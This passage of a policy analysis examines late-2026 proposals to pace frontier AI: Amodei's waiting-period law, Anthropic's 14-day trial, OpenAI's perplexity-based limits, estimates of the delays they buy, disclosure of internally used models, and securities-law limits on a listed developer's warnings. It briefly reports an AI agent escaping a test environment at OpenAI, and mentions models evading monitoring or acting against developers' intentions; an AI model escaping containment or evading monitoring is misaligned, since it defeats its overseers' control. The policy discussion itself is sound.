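In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed conditional commitments about the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build its successors. The aim is to stop models from building ever better models without human understanding. Anthropic has promised to adopt a 14-day version as an experiment.

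OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric.

| Proposal | If | Then | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | A frontier model is significantly more capable | Its developer can't use it to improve later models | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency decides |
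| Anthropic's trial | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic won't use it for research on improving later models | 14 days after training |
| OpenAI's limits | A model would pass an agreed limit | Its developer holds back | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient |

Outsiders can check a fixed waiting period more easily than a judgement about safeguards, but the period may end before anyone has solved the problem. OpenAI's proposal ties progress to safety but leaves more undecided. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't set the first limit or specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

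### How much time would a wait gain?

Research continues during a waiting period, because staff can still use the previous model. Suppose the old model lets a company work twice as fast as people alone, and the new one three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. With the new model it can make up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days, so the wait delays it by 20 days, not 60. The delays add up if the company has to wait again for each new model.

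Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, which have wide uncertainty, of how long the actual proposals would delay automation. If a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

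In the same analysis, Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks has a much smaller effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a week would make little difference to a hospital that needs 63 days to install a patch.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that waiting periods would delay superintelligence by similarly modest amounts, 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They contrast these delays with the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

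Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise inadequate. He calculates that it would gain only 84 days even if disaster were six model generations away and all progress stopped during each wait. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is an argument against a long halt, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could wait 14 days alone and not 30. Constantin reports that OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September after an agent had escaped from a test environment, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that a company can stop alone for a time.

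A waiting period gives notice only if the developer announces when it begins. Even then, Anthropic's promise restricts only the company's own research, so Anthropic could sell a model during the 14-day wait.

### Can perplexity measure the limit?

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

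Loss doesn't measure the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a broad capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

Developers could also easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time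 below a limit to find better training methods.

The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a convincing argument against using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. That is compatible with Kaplan's list, which also includes a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Loss has an advantage over the computation thresholds in current laws because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method, even if computation stays the same.

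David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had opposed mandatory testing, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge is plausible for the parts of the plan that require risk assessments, licensed testers and evaluators inside each company, since small developers would find these harder to afford. It fits the waiting period less well, because the company with the strongest model would lose the most from waiting, and its competitors could use the time to catch up.

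### Models that never go on sale

A rule that requires notice before release misses models that a developer uses only internally. Such models can still affect everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, used unreleased models to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A company could also use an unreleased model to build a much stronger one, and the public's first warning would then be about the stronger model.

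In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that disclosure would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in model development, and that a task force led by Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers at the time.

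Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures that such reports could include. The company proposes to track how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, and it has published first results. A government could use these figures to judge whether a jump is becoming more likely, though they wouldn't help a hospital decide what to repair. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures, which matters because the company would otherwise be reporting on itself.

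Amodei's plan goes further by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally. If notice had been due at first internal use, notice of Mythos Preview would have come 105 days before Fable 5 rather than 63, and 105 days is long enough for an average patch. But the first notice would have been vague, and Anthropic would have had to correct it later.

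### When the developer is a listed company

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait that Anthropic announced 11 days after going public on 19 November 2026. The company's notices can now move its share price, so US securities law affects whom it can tell and how.

Regulation FD, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, restricts selective disclosure. If a listed company's senior officials give important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was accidental. The rule doesn't normally stop a company from warning a government agency or a volunteer who maintains software. It matters more for warnings to partners such as Google, which invested in Anthropic before the listing, and JPMorganChase,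 which trades shares for clients.

The rule has an exception for people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so Anthropic can still give partners early access but should get their agreement first. Insider-trading law may also bar these partners from trading on what they learn. Preventing such trades becomes harder as a developer warns more partners.

Forecasts raise a different problem, because investors may sue if one turns out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from many such lawsuits if they identify a statement as forward-looking and name the important factors that could make it wrong. The protection doesn't apply to statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

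The Act also doesn't protect statements of present fact. If Heron 5's developer were listed, its 70% forecast could be protected, but a claim that the model had already passed the test could not. A cautious lawyer might therefore be more comfortable with a forecast than with the test result that defenders need. Courts expect the warnings to be specific, though, which helps defenders. The specimen's clause about a rival's release would help protect the company, and a hospital could also learn from it what could shorten its 90 days.

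Securities law doesn't generally require a company to disclose every important fact as soon as it learns of it. A publicly traded developer that finds a dangerous capability may therefore be able to stay silent for weeks, unless another law requires disclosure.
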